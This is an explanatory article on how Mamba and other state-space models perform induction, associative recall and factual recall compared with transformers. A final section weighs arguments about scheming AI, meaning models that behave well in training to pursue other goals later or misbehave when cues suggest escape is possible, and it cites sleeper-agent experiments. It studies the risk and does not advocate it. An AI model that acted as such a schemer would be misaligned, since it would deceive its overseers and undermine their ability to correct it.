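3. The induction head copies the token at position 3 to position 5, which raises the score of c as the next token.

If the matching position gets a score of 5 and the other four get 0, softmax gives it e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97% of the attention. None of this depends on what the tokens mean, so researchers can look for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens. *What Survives the Reset* counts a head as an induction head if its average attention from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence is above 0.3.

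The circuit needs two layers because position 3 initially contains nothing about b for the query to match, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) found that two-layer transformers could learn a similar task, but one-layer transformers failed whatever their size, data or training time. However, Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that one layer of attention is enough if the model also has a convolution that covers two positions. The first step therefore only has to move information forward by one position, and attention is one way to do this.

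### Induction in Mamba

Every Mamba layer has a short convolution that combines each position with the three before it and passes the result to the recurrent state. To study how Mamba-130M performs induction, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces the activations along one path through the network with those from a different input. They generated random sequences of the form A B … A, replaced B with another token to make the second input, and measured how much patching each path lowered the logit of B (its score before softmax).

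Of the model's 24 layers, layer 17 mattered most. Replacing its state just before the second A lowered B's logit by 8 to 10, depending on how far apart the two As were. A drop of 9 reduces the odds of B against any other token by a factor of about 8,000. Layer 20 had a much weaker effect, and most other layers had almost none.

The researchers then looked for where the information enters the state of layer 17. Replacing the input to the state at A or B had no effect, but replacing it one position after B lowered the logit by 9 to 17. The convolution at that position still covers both A and B, and further patching confirmed that it carries information from both. In "a b c a b", Mamba would therefore write the pair "b, c" into its state when it reads the second a, at position 4, and use it at position 5. A transformer stores the same association at position 3.

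The design doesn't require this delay, since the convolution at position 3 already covers both b and c. Wang and colleagues don't know why it occurs. The more important difference is that this Mamba circuit does both steps within a single layer, so unlike a transformer, it doesn't need the residual stream to carry the result of the first step to the second.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that induction needs longer contexts to emerge in Mamba than in transformers. This evidence comes from measuring how similar the recurrent states are at matching positions and how large they grow, so it is weaker than evidence from patching.

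### Associative recall

Associative recall is an artificial version of the same task. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the correct next token is 3, the value that followed the key C. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of seven architectures on sequences with 32 key-value pairs and tested where each architecture stores the association.

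They replaced the relevant key with a wrong one, which made the correct answer very unlikely. Then they restored the original activations at one position in the second layer's input. If restoring the value's position makes the correct answer likely again, the model has stored the key alongside the value, as in the transformer's induction circuit. If only restoring the query's position does so, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. The table shows the probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for the widest models.

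| Architecture | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based (short convolutions and linear attention) | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet (a linear recurrence) | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Mamba and transformers look completely different in this test. But when Arora and colleagues patched the inside of Mamba's layers, they found that the first layer's convolution moves information about a key to the position of the next key in nine of the ten Mamba models that performed reasonably well. In the example, information about C moves to F, one position after the value 3. Wang and colleagues found the same delay in models that other researchers trained on a different task. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba does perform induction, if induction is defined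 as requiring two stages but not two layers.

Mamba failed with no convolution or with one of width 1, and its performance jumped at a width of 2. A convolution of width 2 reaches back only one position, so it can't carry a key two positions forward within one layer. The task therefore probably doesn't require that delay.

The convolution isn't necessary for every kind of recall either. Arora and colleagues designed a second task, associative treecall, in which a grammar generates the sequences and a key can be several tokens away from its value. Without convolutions, the widest Mamba still gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%. It now stored the key at the value's position and used two layers, much like a transformer. A state-space model can therefore learn the transformer's version of the circuit without attention.

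### How much of this is the convolution?

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, measured the effects of the convolution and the recurrence separately. They trained one-layer models with about 29,000 parameters and a state of 1,024 numbers. With 32 pairs to recall, adding a convolution raised the accuracy of Gated DeltaNet from 0.518 to 0.983 and that of Mamba-2 from 0.151 to 0.592. The convolution doesn't enlarge the state, so these gains don't come from extra memory.

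However, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, argued that Mamba can recover much of its recall without the convolution if the learning rate is well tuned. Boesch and Wee tested this in their own models. At the best learning rate they tried, Gated DeltaNet reached 0.870 without the convolution and 0.999 with it, so most of the original gap came from poor tuning. Mamba-2 never got above 0.172 without the convolution, but their version of Mamba-2 trains less well than the official one, which may exaggerate its dependence on the convolution.

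The same experiments show why a recurrent model's failure at recall is weak evidence that the task needs attention. Recurrent models that could recall 32 pairs performed at chance when they had to find one of 4 pairs followed by many distracting tokens, while a two-layer attention model solved this task. Boesch and Wee then trained the same recurrent architecture with a curriculum that varied the distance between the pairs and the query. Accuracy rose from 0.021 to 1.000 in the best case, and seven of ten runs learned the task. With sequences of 256 tokens, this curriculum failed in all nine runs, but a second curriculum that gradually increased the distance succeeded in four of five. At a width of 128 instead of 32, every architecture solved the ordinary recall task.

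### Gathering and aggregating in larger models

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, looked for a similar mechanism in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters trained on ordinary text. They mostly used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions answered with a letter. In the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, a "gather" head collects the contents of each answer option at the line break that ends it. A later "aggregate" head attends from the end of the prompt to these line breaks and puts most of its weight on the correct one.

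Bick and colleagues removed all the layers after these two heads, along with the other heads in the same two layers. The pruned model still scored 66% on MMLU, but disabling either head reduced its score to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The full model depends on them less. When it had to look up one entry in a list of 20, its accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head, so other heads must do some of the same work.

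Falcon-Mamba-7B has no attention but also relies on two layers. The researchers restricted the important channels in the first layer to information within an answer option, and those in the second to the ends of the options. The restrictions didn't lower accuracy, which is good evidence that the channels gather and aggregate. Aggregating seems to be harder without attention. It took four channels to recover 86% of the pruned Mamba's score, while one head recovered 98% in Llama. Bick and colleagues also found the mechanism in Llamba-8B, but this Mamba-2 model learned by imitating Llama layer by layer, so it isn't independent evidence.

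Models that have both attention and state-space layers use attention for the second step, aggregation. In the hybrid Zamba2-7B, preventing nine attention heads from aggregating lowered the MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9%, even though every state-space layer was intact. Performance on tasks that mainly test knowledge stayed at about 70%. A Mamba-2 copy of Llama scored 33% on MMLU when each of its layers was trained separately. Restoring a single attention head from the original in layer 17 raised the score to 44%, and restoring the whole layer raised it to 50%.

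### Do these studies agree?

Bick and colleagues present their result as contradicting the claim that state-space models retrieve directly. They attribute the difference to Arora and colleagues' use of shallow models trained on artificial tasks. Much of the contradiction disappears once we include what the convolution does. All three groups find that Mamba first brings related pieces of information together and then retrieves them by content, as transformers do.

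The studies differ on where the two steps happen. Wang and colleagues and Arora and colleagues found both in one layer of Mamba, while Bick and colleagues found them in two. Distance may explain the difference. An answer option is often longer than four tokens, so a convolution of width 4 can't gather it, and an earlier recurrent layer has to. The treecall results support this only partly. Mamba used two layers without a convolution, but with a convolution it retrieved the answer in a single layer, even though the distances varied.

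Transformers and Mamba therefore use the same algorithm at a coarse level but implement it differently, as the clock and pizza networks do for modular addition. Disabling the association in Mamba requires intervening in a different place from where a transformer stores it.

### Factual recall

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024), the researchers compared how Mamba-2.8b and the similarly sized Pythia-2.8b retrieve facts from their weights. They gave the model a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", replaced the name with Pelé, and then restored one activation from the original run. The indirect effect of that activation is

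IE = (p_restored − p_replaced) / (p_original − p_replaced)

where each p is the probability of the original answer, "basketball". If the probability is 0.8 originally, 0.1 with the wrong name and 0.45 after the restoration, the indirect effect is 0.5.

In both models, across 400 facts, the last token of the name mattered in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt mattered in the late layers. The change from one to the other was sharper in Mamba, at around layer 46.

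Pythia and Mamba split the stages between components differently. In Pythia, MLP outputs have an effect at the name but not at the end of the prompt, while in Mamba no component has a strong effect only at the name. The output of Mamba's state-space part matters only at the end, similar to attention in transformers. The matrix that writes each layer's output into the residual stream matters at both positions. The stages therefore occur in the same order with or without attention and separate MLPs, but each stage maps neatly to one component only when the model has those components.

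Sharma and colleagues could also edit facts in Mamba with ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues had developed for transformers in 2022. It treats a weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key k. In its simplest form, the edit that makes W return a new value v is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The edited matrix W′ maps k to v and gives the same result as before for any vector perpendicular to k. The full method also takes steps to protect unrelated facts. In transformers, ROME edits a matrix in the MLP. Mamba has no MLP, but editing any of three matrices worked well across a range of early and middle layers. The edits usually still worked when the prompt was reworded and left similar facts unchanged.

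### Identifying the right person

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied prompts that introduce three friends, such as Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and end with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The correct next word is Lucas. Mamba-370m, the 48-layer model they used, gets about 96% of these prompts right.

Layer 39 was a bottleneck. The researchers blocked the useful flow of information between tokens in every layer, then re-enabled one layer at a time until accuracy returned to about 90%. Every resulting set of layers included layers 39 and 15, and layer 39 was always re-enabled first. The researchers could also make the model output a different name by changing what layer 39 received.

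The convolution in layer 39 moves each name one position forward before it enters the state. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay on this task in the smaller Mamba-130M. Three separate groups have now found the delay across induction, associative recall and object identification. All of them studied the original Mamba design, so the delay might be absent from Mamba-2 or from recurrent models with a different convolution. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso worked out only part of the circuit, so we can't tell whether the remaining steps match those in a transformer.

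### Methods that read or steer the residual stream

If Mamba's residual stream works like a transformer's, methods that use only the residual stream should work on Mamba with little change. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three such methods on Mamba and RWKV in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*

The tuned lens estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Because the stream h at layer l is a running sum, a small trained map can translate it into the form that the output step expects:

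prediction at layer l = softmax(Norm(A_l h_l + b_l) W)

Here W is the model's own output matrix, and A_l and b_l are trained separately for each layer. In both recurrent designs, as in transformers, the predictions improved steadily with depth and were better than those of the "logit lens", which leaves out the trained map. Mamba's predictions from early layers were worse than those of the other models, probably because it uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens.

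Paulo and colleagues point out that the tuned lens relies on "pre-norm" blocks as well as a residual connection. These blocks normalise a copy of the stream without normalising the running sum itself. The original transformer normalised the sum after every addition, and it isn't clear that the tuned lens would work with that design. Nearly all recent transformers are pre-norm, as are Mamba and RWKV.

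The second method, contrastive activation addition, steers a model's behaviour. Researchers average the residual stream over answers that show some behaviour, subtract the average over answers that don't, and add the difference to the stream while the model runs. Paulo and colleagues tried this with seven behaviours. The largest change in probability was about 0.15 in Mamba-2.8b, for answers that express a survival instinct, and about 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. For some behaviours, such as sycophancy, steering did almost nothing in either model. At 7 billion parameters, RWKV responded less strongly but more consistently than Llama 2.

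For the third, the researchers trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes on easy questions without Bob and used them to read the correct answers to hard questions with Bob. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. Averaged over 11 tasks, a probe based on differences between averages scored 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM, and logistic regression scored 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in BTLM. A detector for Bob's presence in the prompt did slightly worse in Mamba (0.76 to 0.82, depending on the probe) than in BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

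These effects are moderate in both kinds of model. The methods work about as well in one as in the other, but steering does not work very well in either.

### Reading a recurrent state

Recurrent models also store information outside the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues could steer Mamba and RWKV by changing the recurrent state directly. Changing both the state and the stream had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, as expected given that the stream feeds the state.

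In Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, each token writes a matrix into the state, so the vector features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream can't replace a write. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) therefore trained an autoencoder whose features are matrices of the same shape as the model's writes. At 92.4% of positions in three layers of the hybrid model Qwen3.5-0.8B, replacing a write with the best-matching feature disturbed the output less than deleting the write did. The figure for Mamba-2-370M was 88.1%.

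Deleting the write is an easy baseline to beat, but the features also did much better than random matrices. However, a similar test on a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 gave results at chance. A formula that accurately predicted the effect of small edits in Gated DeltaNet failed for Mamba-2. When Young retrained the autoencoder from another seed, fewer than 1% of the individual features recurred.

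### A substitute for attention patterns

Much of what researchers know about transformers comes from attention patterns, which show how much each position takes from every other. The test for induction heads, for example, reads these patterns directly. Mamba doesn't compute any, but we can derive something similar. Sieber and colleagues write the output of a linear recurrence as a weighted sum of all inputs so far, with the weights

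Φᵢⱼ = Cᵢ Aᵢ Aᵢ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁ Bⱼ

for the effect of an earlier input j on output i. B writes the input into the state, the As carry it forward, and C reads it out.

These weights are less convenient than attention patterns because they can be negative and don't have to add up to one. The original Mamba also has a separate set of weights for each of its many channels, while a transformer layer might have one set for each of a few dozen heads. The weights also leave out the convolution, which performs one of the two steps in Mamba's induction circuit.

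Intervening on them is harder too. In a transformer, we can stop one position from attending to another without changing anything else in that layer. In Mamba, a convolution mixes each token with its neighbours and a non-linearity acts on the mixture before anything reaches the state, so we can't remove one token's contribution separately. Sharma and colleagues found that this kind of patching didn't transfer easily, although their other methods did. The substitute can still support causal tests, since Bick and colleagues used such weights to restrict what Falcon-Mamba's channels could read.

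Whether a method transfers therefore depends on which part of the model it reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), still lists transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

Many transformers give a large share of their attention to positions that contain little useful information, often the first token. Xiao and colleagues named these positions attention sinks. In the transformers that Bick and colleagues studied, even gather and aggregate heads gave some attention to these sinks.

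The usual explanation for attention sinks is that they effectively turn a head off when nothing in the text matches its query. Softmax weights must add up to one even then. If five positions all have a score of 0, each gets 20% of the attention, and the head adds the average of five irrelevant values to the residual stream. If the first token instead has a score of 5 and a value close to zero, it gets 97% of the attention and the head adds almost nothing.

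Massive activations, the huge values that Delisle and Tan found could dominate a sparse autoencoder, often occur at the same positions as attention sinks. They may help create sinks through normalisation. For example, dividing the vector (1000, 1, −2, 3) by its root mean square, 500, gives roughly (2, 0, 0, 0), and changing any of the small entries makes almost no difference. One enormous entry therefore gives a position nearly the same key and value whatever the token is, as a sink requires.

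Two experiments from 2024 support this account. Sun and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in which every attention head had an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token, and massive activations did not develop. Xiangming Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with weights that don't have to add up to one, and found no attention sinks in models with up to a billion parameters. Sinks therefore seem to depend on the requirement that weights add up to one rather than on attention itself. Mamba doesn't have this requirement, and its gate can switch off a layer's output directly.

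Massive activations are less closely tied to softmax. The 2024 Mamba-R paper found tokens with unusually large activations in an earlier Mamba image model, mostly in empty parts of the background. Such activations can evidently arise without softmax attention, but we don't know whether they have the same function in Mamba.

### Mechanisms and the components they need

The evidence about attention is much better than that about the residual stream. Nobody in these studies removed the stream from a model, as Raghu and colleagues did with single blocks of vision transformers, or added it to a model that lacked it, as Fu and colleagues did with the LSTM. The entries below for the stream are therefore inferred from how the circuits and methods work.

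| Mechanism or method | What it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Induction in two layers | a way to move information between positions in both layers, and a residual stream between them; not attention | transformers of many sizes; small Mambas without convolutions, on one artificial task |
| Induction in one layer, with a delay of one position | a short convolution and a recurrent state | **one small pretrained model** (Mamba-130M), and small models trained on artificial tasks |
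| Gathering and aggregating | retrieval by content; not attention, but attention does the second step better | one transformer, one independently trained Mamba and one hybrid, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Factual recall in an early and a late stage | neither attention nor separate MLPs | one Mamba and one transformer, each with 2.8 billion parameters |
| MLPs that matter only in the early stage of recall | separate MLPs | the same two models |
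| Object identification through a bottleneck layer | in Mamba, a convolution and a recurrent state | **one small model** (Mamba-370m); the delay also in Mamba-130M |
| Tuned lens | a residual stream with pre-norm blocks | transformers, Mamba and RWKV |
| Steering and probes | activations to read or change, here in the residual stream | transformers and Mamba; steering also in RWKV |
| Replacing single writes to memory | a recurrent state that tokens write matrices into | **mainly one small hybrid** (Qwen3.5-0.8B), with partial transfer to Mamba-2-370M |
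| Attention sinks | attention weights that must add up to one | transformers with and without softmax |
| Massive activations | unclear; softmax encourages them but isn't always necessary | transformers, and Mamba models for images |

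## How arguments about scheming use evidence on simplicity

A model schemes if it behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses the word only for models that do this to gain power for themselves or other AIs. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) calls the behavior deceptive alignment. A schemer and an honest model can give the same answers throughout training, so the training data can't distinguish them, just as four examples couldn't distinguish parity from copying the first bit. Which one training produces then depends on its inductive bias, so both sides of the debate cite evidence on simplicity.

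Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that ordinary training methods produce a schemer when the model being trained pursues goals, understands its own situation and is somewhat better than human-level. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

### The case from simplicity

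Hubinger compares three models that all understand perfectly what their trainers want. One has the trainers' goal built in. Another has a pointer to it, and wants whatever a certain source, such as a person's instructions, specifies. The third wants something else over the long term, such as gold coins, and behaves well so that it will survive training. In each case the model's complexity is

K(model) = K(world model) + K(planner) + K(goal)

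All three need the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ only in the last term. A complicated training goal takes a long description, and a pointer that always picks out the right source can be long too. The schemer's goal can be as short as the shortest long-term goal. If training picks the simplest model that fits the data, a complicated enough training goal will produce a schemer.

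Hubinger grants that real models will be messier than this. A schemer also has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal. This takes extra computation, so a bias towards fast computation would make scheming less likely. Hubinger expects developers to move away from that bias, because larger models generalise better. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

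### Counting goals, functions and programs

According to the counting argument, almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme, but few goals lead to good behaviour without scheming, so there are "more" schemers among the models that do well in training. Training may still favour non-schemers as a class, just as someone in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one may eat at a Mexican one because he prefers the food. Carlsmith therefore doesn't conclude that training will probably produce a schemer. In his "hazy" version of the argument, he concludes only that scheming deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to expect otherwise.

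Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. There are 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A training set of 992 additions leaves 19,999^99,999,008 functions that fit, nearly all of them useless on new pairs. If all these functions were equally likely, networks would overfit, but in practice they learn to add. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't treat all goals as equally likely either, and that the hazy version of the counting argument has the same flaw.

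In the comments on their essay, Hubinger agreed that counting functions fails, but argued that we should count programs. If a rule takes n bits to write down, the remaining bits of a long program can be anything, so the rule gets a share of 2⁻ⁿ of all long programs. Memorising the data takes more bits and gets a smaller share, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. (Weighting programs in this way gives the Solomonoff prior.) Now let a be the number of bits needed to specify an aligned goal, and l the number needed to specify only that the goal is long-term. Then

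share of schemers / share of aligned models = 2^(a − l)

With a = 40 and l = 30, schemers have 1,024 times the share, even if each scheming goal takes 50 bits to write out in full.

The parody doesn't apply to this version, but this version assumes that l is smaller than a. Belrose also saw no reason to expect reasoning about such programs to apply to neural networks. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) continues the dispute and describes the general form of a counting argument as holding only "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. Evidence about inductive bias could provide such a reason.

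### From a measured prior to a scheming model

To get from experiments on small networks to a conclusion about scheming, we need four premises:

1. Training favours functions with a large share of the prior P(f).
2. The share that researchers measure in one architecture informs us about another.
3. The preference survives fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its behaviour.
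4. The policy in question (the model's rule for what to do in each situation) is the simpler one by the measure that the experiments used.

The same inference can count for or against scheming, depending on whether the scheming policy or the honest one is simpler.

### Does training follow the prior?

Hubinger relies on the finding by Mingard and colleagues that gradient descent and random sampling reach the same functions with similar probabilities. This is decent evidence for small networks trained on clean data. But the agreement was much worse when training labels were wrong. In tests of the volume hypothesis, randomly sampled networks that fit the training data did worse than networks trained with SGD, and in some state-space models the path of training determined the outcome.

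How much this matters depends on how large the difference in simplicity is. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the prior outweighs other influences only when functions differ in probability by many orders of magnitude. Hubinger says it is unclear whether honest models are 10 bits more complex than schemers or 10,000. Ten bits is a factor of about 1,000, which other features of training could plausibly outweigh. A difference of 10,000 bits is a factor of about 10³⁰¹⁰, which a change of batch size seems unlikely to offset.

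Carlsmith is more optimistic that training can overcome a large gap. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal that does well in training. If each step of gradient descent can halve the options, 100 extra steps are enough to find a non-scheming goal, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. However, the steps must favour honest models, and reward can't do this directly while honest and scheming models behave identically. The pressure has to come from something else, such as the computation schemers use to decide whether to behave.

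### Each architecture as its own reference machine

At ordinary initial weights, transformers, LSTMs and MLPs all favour simple functions, but they differ in how strongly, and sometimes in which functions they favour. When two policies fit the same data, we need to know which one a given architecture favours, and the shared preference for simplicity may not be enough to predict that.

Kolmogorov complexity might seem to solve this problem, because it describes the function rather than the network. But it depends on the reference machine, the universal computer whose programs we measure. Suppose policy A is d bits simpler than policy B on machine U. Let c be the length of a program that makes machine V imitate U, and c′ the length of one that makes U imitate V. Then

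K_V(B) − K_V(A) ≥ d − (c + c′)

If c and c′ are both 1,000 bits, A is certain to be simpler on V only if it is more than 2,000 bits simpler on U. If A is only 50 bits simpler on U, the order could reverse on V.

People often ignore these constants because they are tiny compared with the length of a long program. That is reasonable when estimating a policy's total complexity. But we are comparing two policies that share nearly all their complexity, so the shared part cancels and the constants may be larger than the remaining difference. Carlsmith says it isn't clear to him when such constants matter to the argument. The inequality shows that they can matter whenever that difference is smaller than the sum of the constants.

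We can also treat each architecture as its own machine and define a function's complexity in that architecture as −log₂ P(f) bits. About one in 30,000 random LSTMs computed five-bit parity, so its complexity for an LSTM is about 15 bits. None of 10 million random transformers computed it, so its complexity for a transformer is probably more than 21 bits. The two complexities therefore probably differ by at least 6 bits, for a function with only 32 inputs. For larger functions, we can't rely on the invariance theorem to limit the difference, because it requires machines that can run each other's programs, and a network of fixed size generally can't.

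Defining cost this way also makes it trivially true that networks prefer simple functions. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" and warns against confusing it with Occam's razor, the substantive claim that simpler hypotheses are more likely. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) similarly points out that any predictor has *some* simplicity bias, because every predictor corresponds to some measure of description length. It argues that treating the prior measured by Mingard and colleagues as a proxy for "the" universal simplicity prior doesn't seem "very useful, or even meaningful".

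That criticism is fair for the link to a universal prior, but the experiments don't need one, because researchers can define Lempel-Ziv complexity, sensitivity and the length of a logical formula without using P(f). Random networks tend to compute functions that are simple by all of these measures. Carlsmith notes that such agreement could support "simplicity realism", the view that different measures all track one objective property, though he doesn't want to assume it. Evidence from one architecture is therefore a reasonable guide to another when the measures agree that one function is much simpler than another. We don't know how these measures would rank two policies that differ mainly in their goals, so the evidence is a poor guide in that case.

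### What changes after pretraining

Carlsmith also suspects that the coding-theorem bound has very little content. Under any probability distribution, likely outcomes have short encodings for someone who already knows the distribution, so "probable means simple" could be true of anything. This objection has a good answer for random networks, because the map from weights to functions is so simple that knowing it barely shortens a function's description.

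This reply no longer works once a model has been pretrained. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already contain most of what the model knows, so the map from small changes in those weights to behaviour has a very long description. For example, answering questions in French is extremely complex to specify from scratch, but it takes only a small change to a model that already knows French. The relevant complexity is then that of the policy given the pretrained model, K(policy | pretrained model), and experiments on random networks provide almost no evidence about it.

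Experiments on trained models are more relevant. Deora and colleagues found that when several rules fit a transformer's prompt, its preference for simple ones depended on the training data. Reinforcement learning can also produce a simple but unintended goal. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent in a video game learned to go right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand edge. Putting the coin in random places in a few per cent of the training episodes fixed this. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay took the result as evidence against the idea that training usually finds one of the many strange goals that fit the data. Another replied that the result was weak evidence about scheming because those agents were far from capable of it.

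Hubinger cited his own work on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers deliberately trained to behave deceptively. Further training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. A critic in the same discussion objected that, because the researchers had trained the behaviour in, the experiment couldn't show that deception would arise on its own or that training would fail to remove it if it did. This is a strong objection to using the result as evidence that scheming is likely. But the result also counts against assuming that biases stay the same with scale, since what happened in the small models didn't predict what happened in the large ones. Extrapolating to large language models from networks that take seven-bit inputs is a much bigger step.

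### Which policy is simpler?

"Simple" means different things in the experiments and in the arguments for scheming. In the experiments, a function is simple if a list of its outputs compresses well or if small changes to the input rarely change the output, and the inputs are often strings of a few dozen bits or fewer. In the arguments for scheming, a model is simple if its goal has a short description. A function can be simple by one measure and not by another. Parity, for example, has a short description, but flipping any input bit changes its output. Belrose explicitly does not use "simplicity" to refer to the Solomonoff prior.

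Belrose and Pope use a measure close to sensitivity. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, but a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues show that it could escape. This argument has the advantage of using a bias that researchers have measured. However, average sensitivity barely registers a rare change. Suppose a policy outputs 1 if k particular bits out of n are all 1, and otherwise outputs 0. Its sensitivity is

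S = (k/n) × 2^(1 − k)

For n = 40 and k = 10, this is about 0.0005. The policy that always outputs 0 has a score of 0, and the sparse parity that transformers learn well has a score of 0.1. A bias against high average sensitivity therefore doesn't rule out a policy that misbehaves only in rare circumstances.

Description length penalises this rare switch much more heavily, since it takes about 30 bits to specify which ten of the 40 input bits matter. Hubinger could reply that a schemer doesn't need to store its trigger, because it can work out when it is safe to misbehave from its knowledge of the world, much of which an honest model also needs. A cue that is subtle in the input could also be a strong signal in later layers, if the model has learned for other reasons to recognise tests.

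Belrose and Pope also argue that deep networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, which would make it hard for them to carry out the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to require. This idea comes from work on residual connections, so it may not apply to networks without them. The argument is also weaker for models that write down their reasoning, because they can spread a long chain over many passes. For example, parity stopped being fragile for Hahn and Rofin's transformers once they wrote down intermediate results.

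Carlsmith tries to estimate how much simpler a schemer's goal could be. Any capable model will already have concepts such as honesty and reward, so only the information needed to turn a concept into a goal should count. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average to point to one. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. The extra reasoning that scheming requires might also need parameters, which could cancel the advantage of a simpler goal.

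How much a 50-bit advantage matters depends on why training favours simplicity. If simple goals help by freeing up parameters for other uses, the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing, saving 50 parameters makes practically no difference. But if training samples from a prior in which every extra bit halves the probability, a goal that is 50 bits simpler is about 10¹⁵ times as likely. The simplicity argument therefore requires both a prior of that kind and a training process that follows it closely.

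The argument also implies, oddly, that if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a strong enough simplicity bias would produce models with that goal, even if hydrogen played no part in their training. Carlsmith doubts this would happen. One could reply that goals related to training are easier for a model to adopt, but then the trainers' intended goal would be easier to adopt too.

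Both sides also appeal to the fact that networks generalise well. Belrose and Pope argue from this that deep learning is strongly biased towards the behaviour people want, since it would otherwise have little economic use. Hubinger draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because a learner that finds simple strategies covering a lot of data might find deception. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that identifying a simplicity bias doesn't explain why that bias is good. For predictions about the world, part of the explanation may be that real patterns are often simple. Carlsmith notes that this applies less readily to goals, because there is no "true goal" for a simple one to approximate. A network's success on new tasks is therefore better evidence about its abilities than about its motives.

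A more direct test would compare goals instead of bit strings. Researchers could fine-tune many copies of a pretrained transformer and a pretrained hybrid on behaviour that two goals explain equally well, then count how often each goal predicts what the copies do in new situations. The test could use harmless goals and still show whether both architectures prefer the same goal, and whether that goal has the shorter description.
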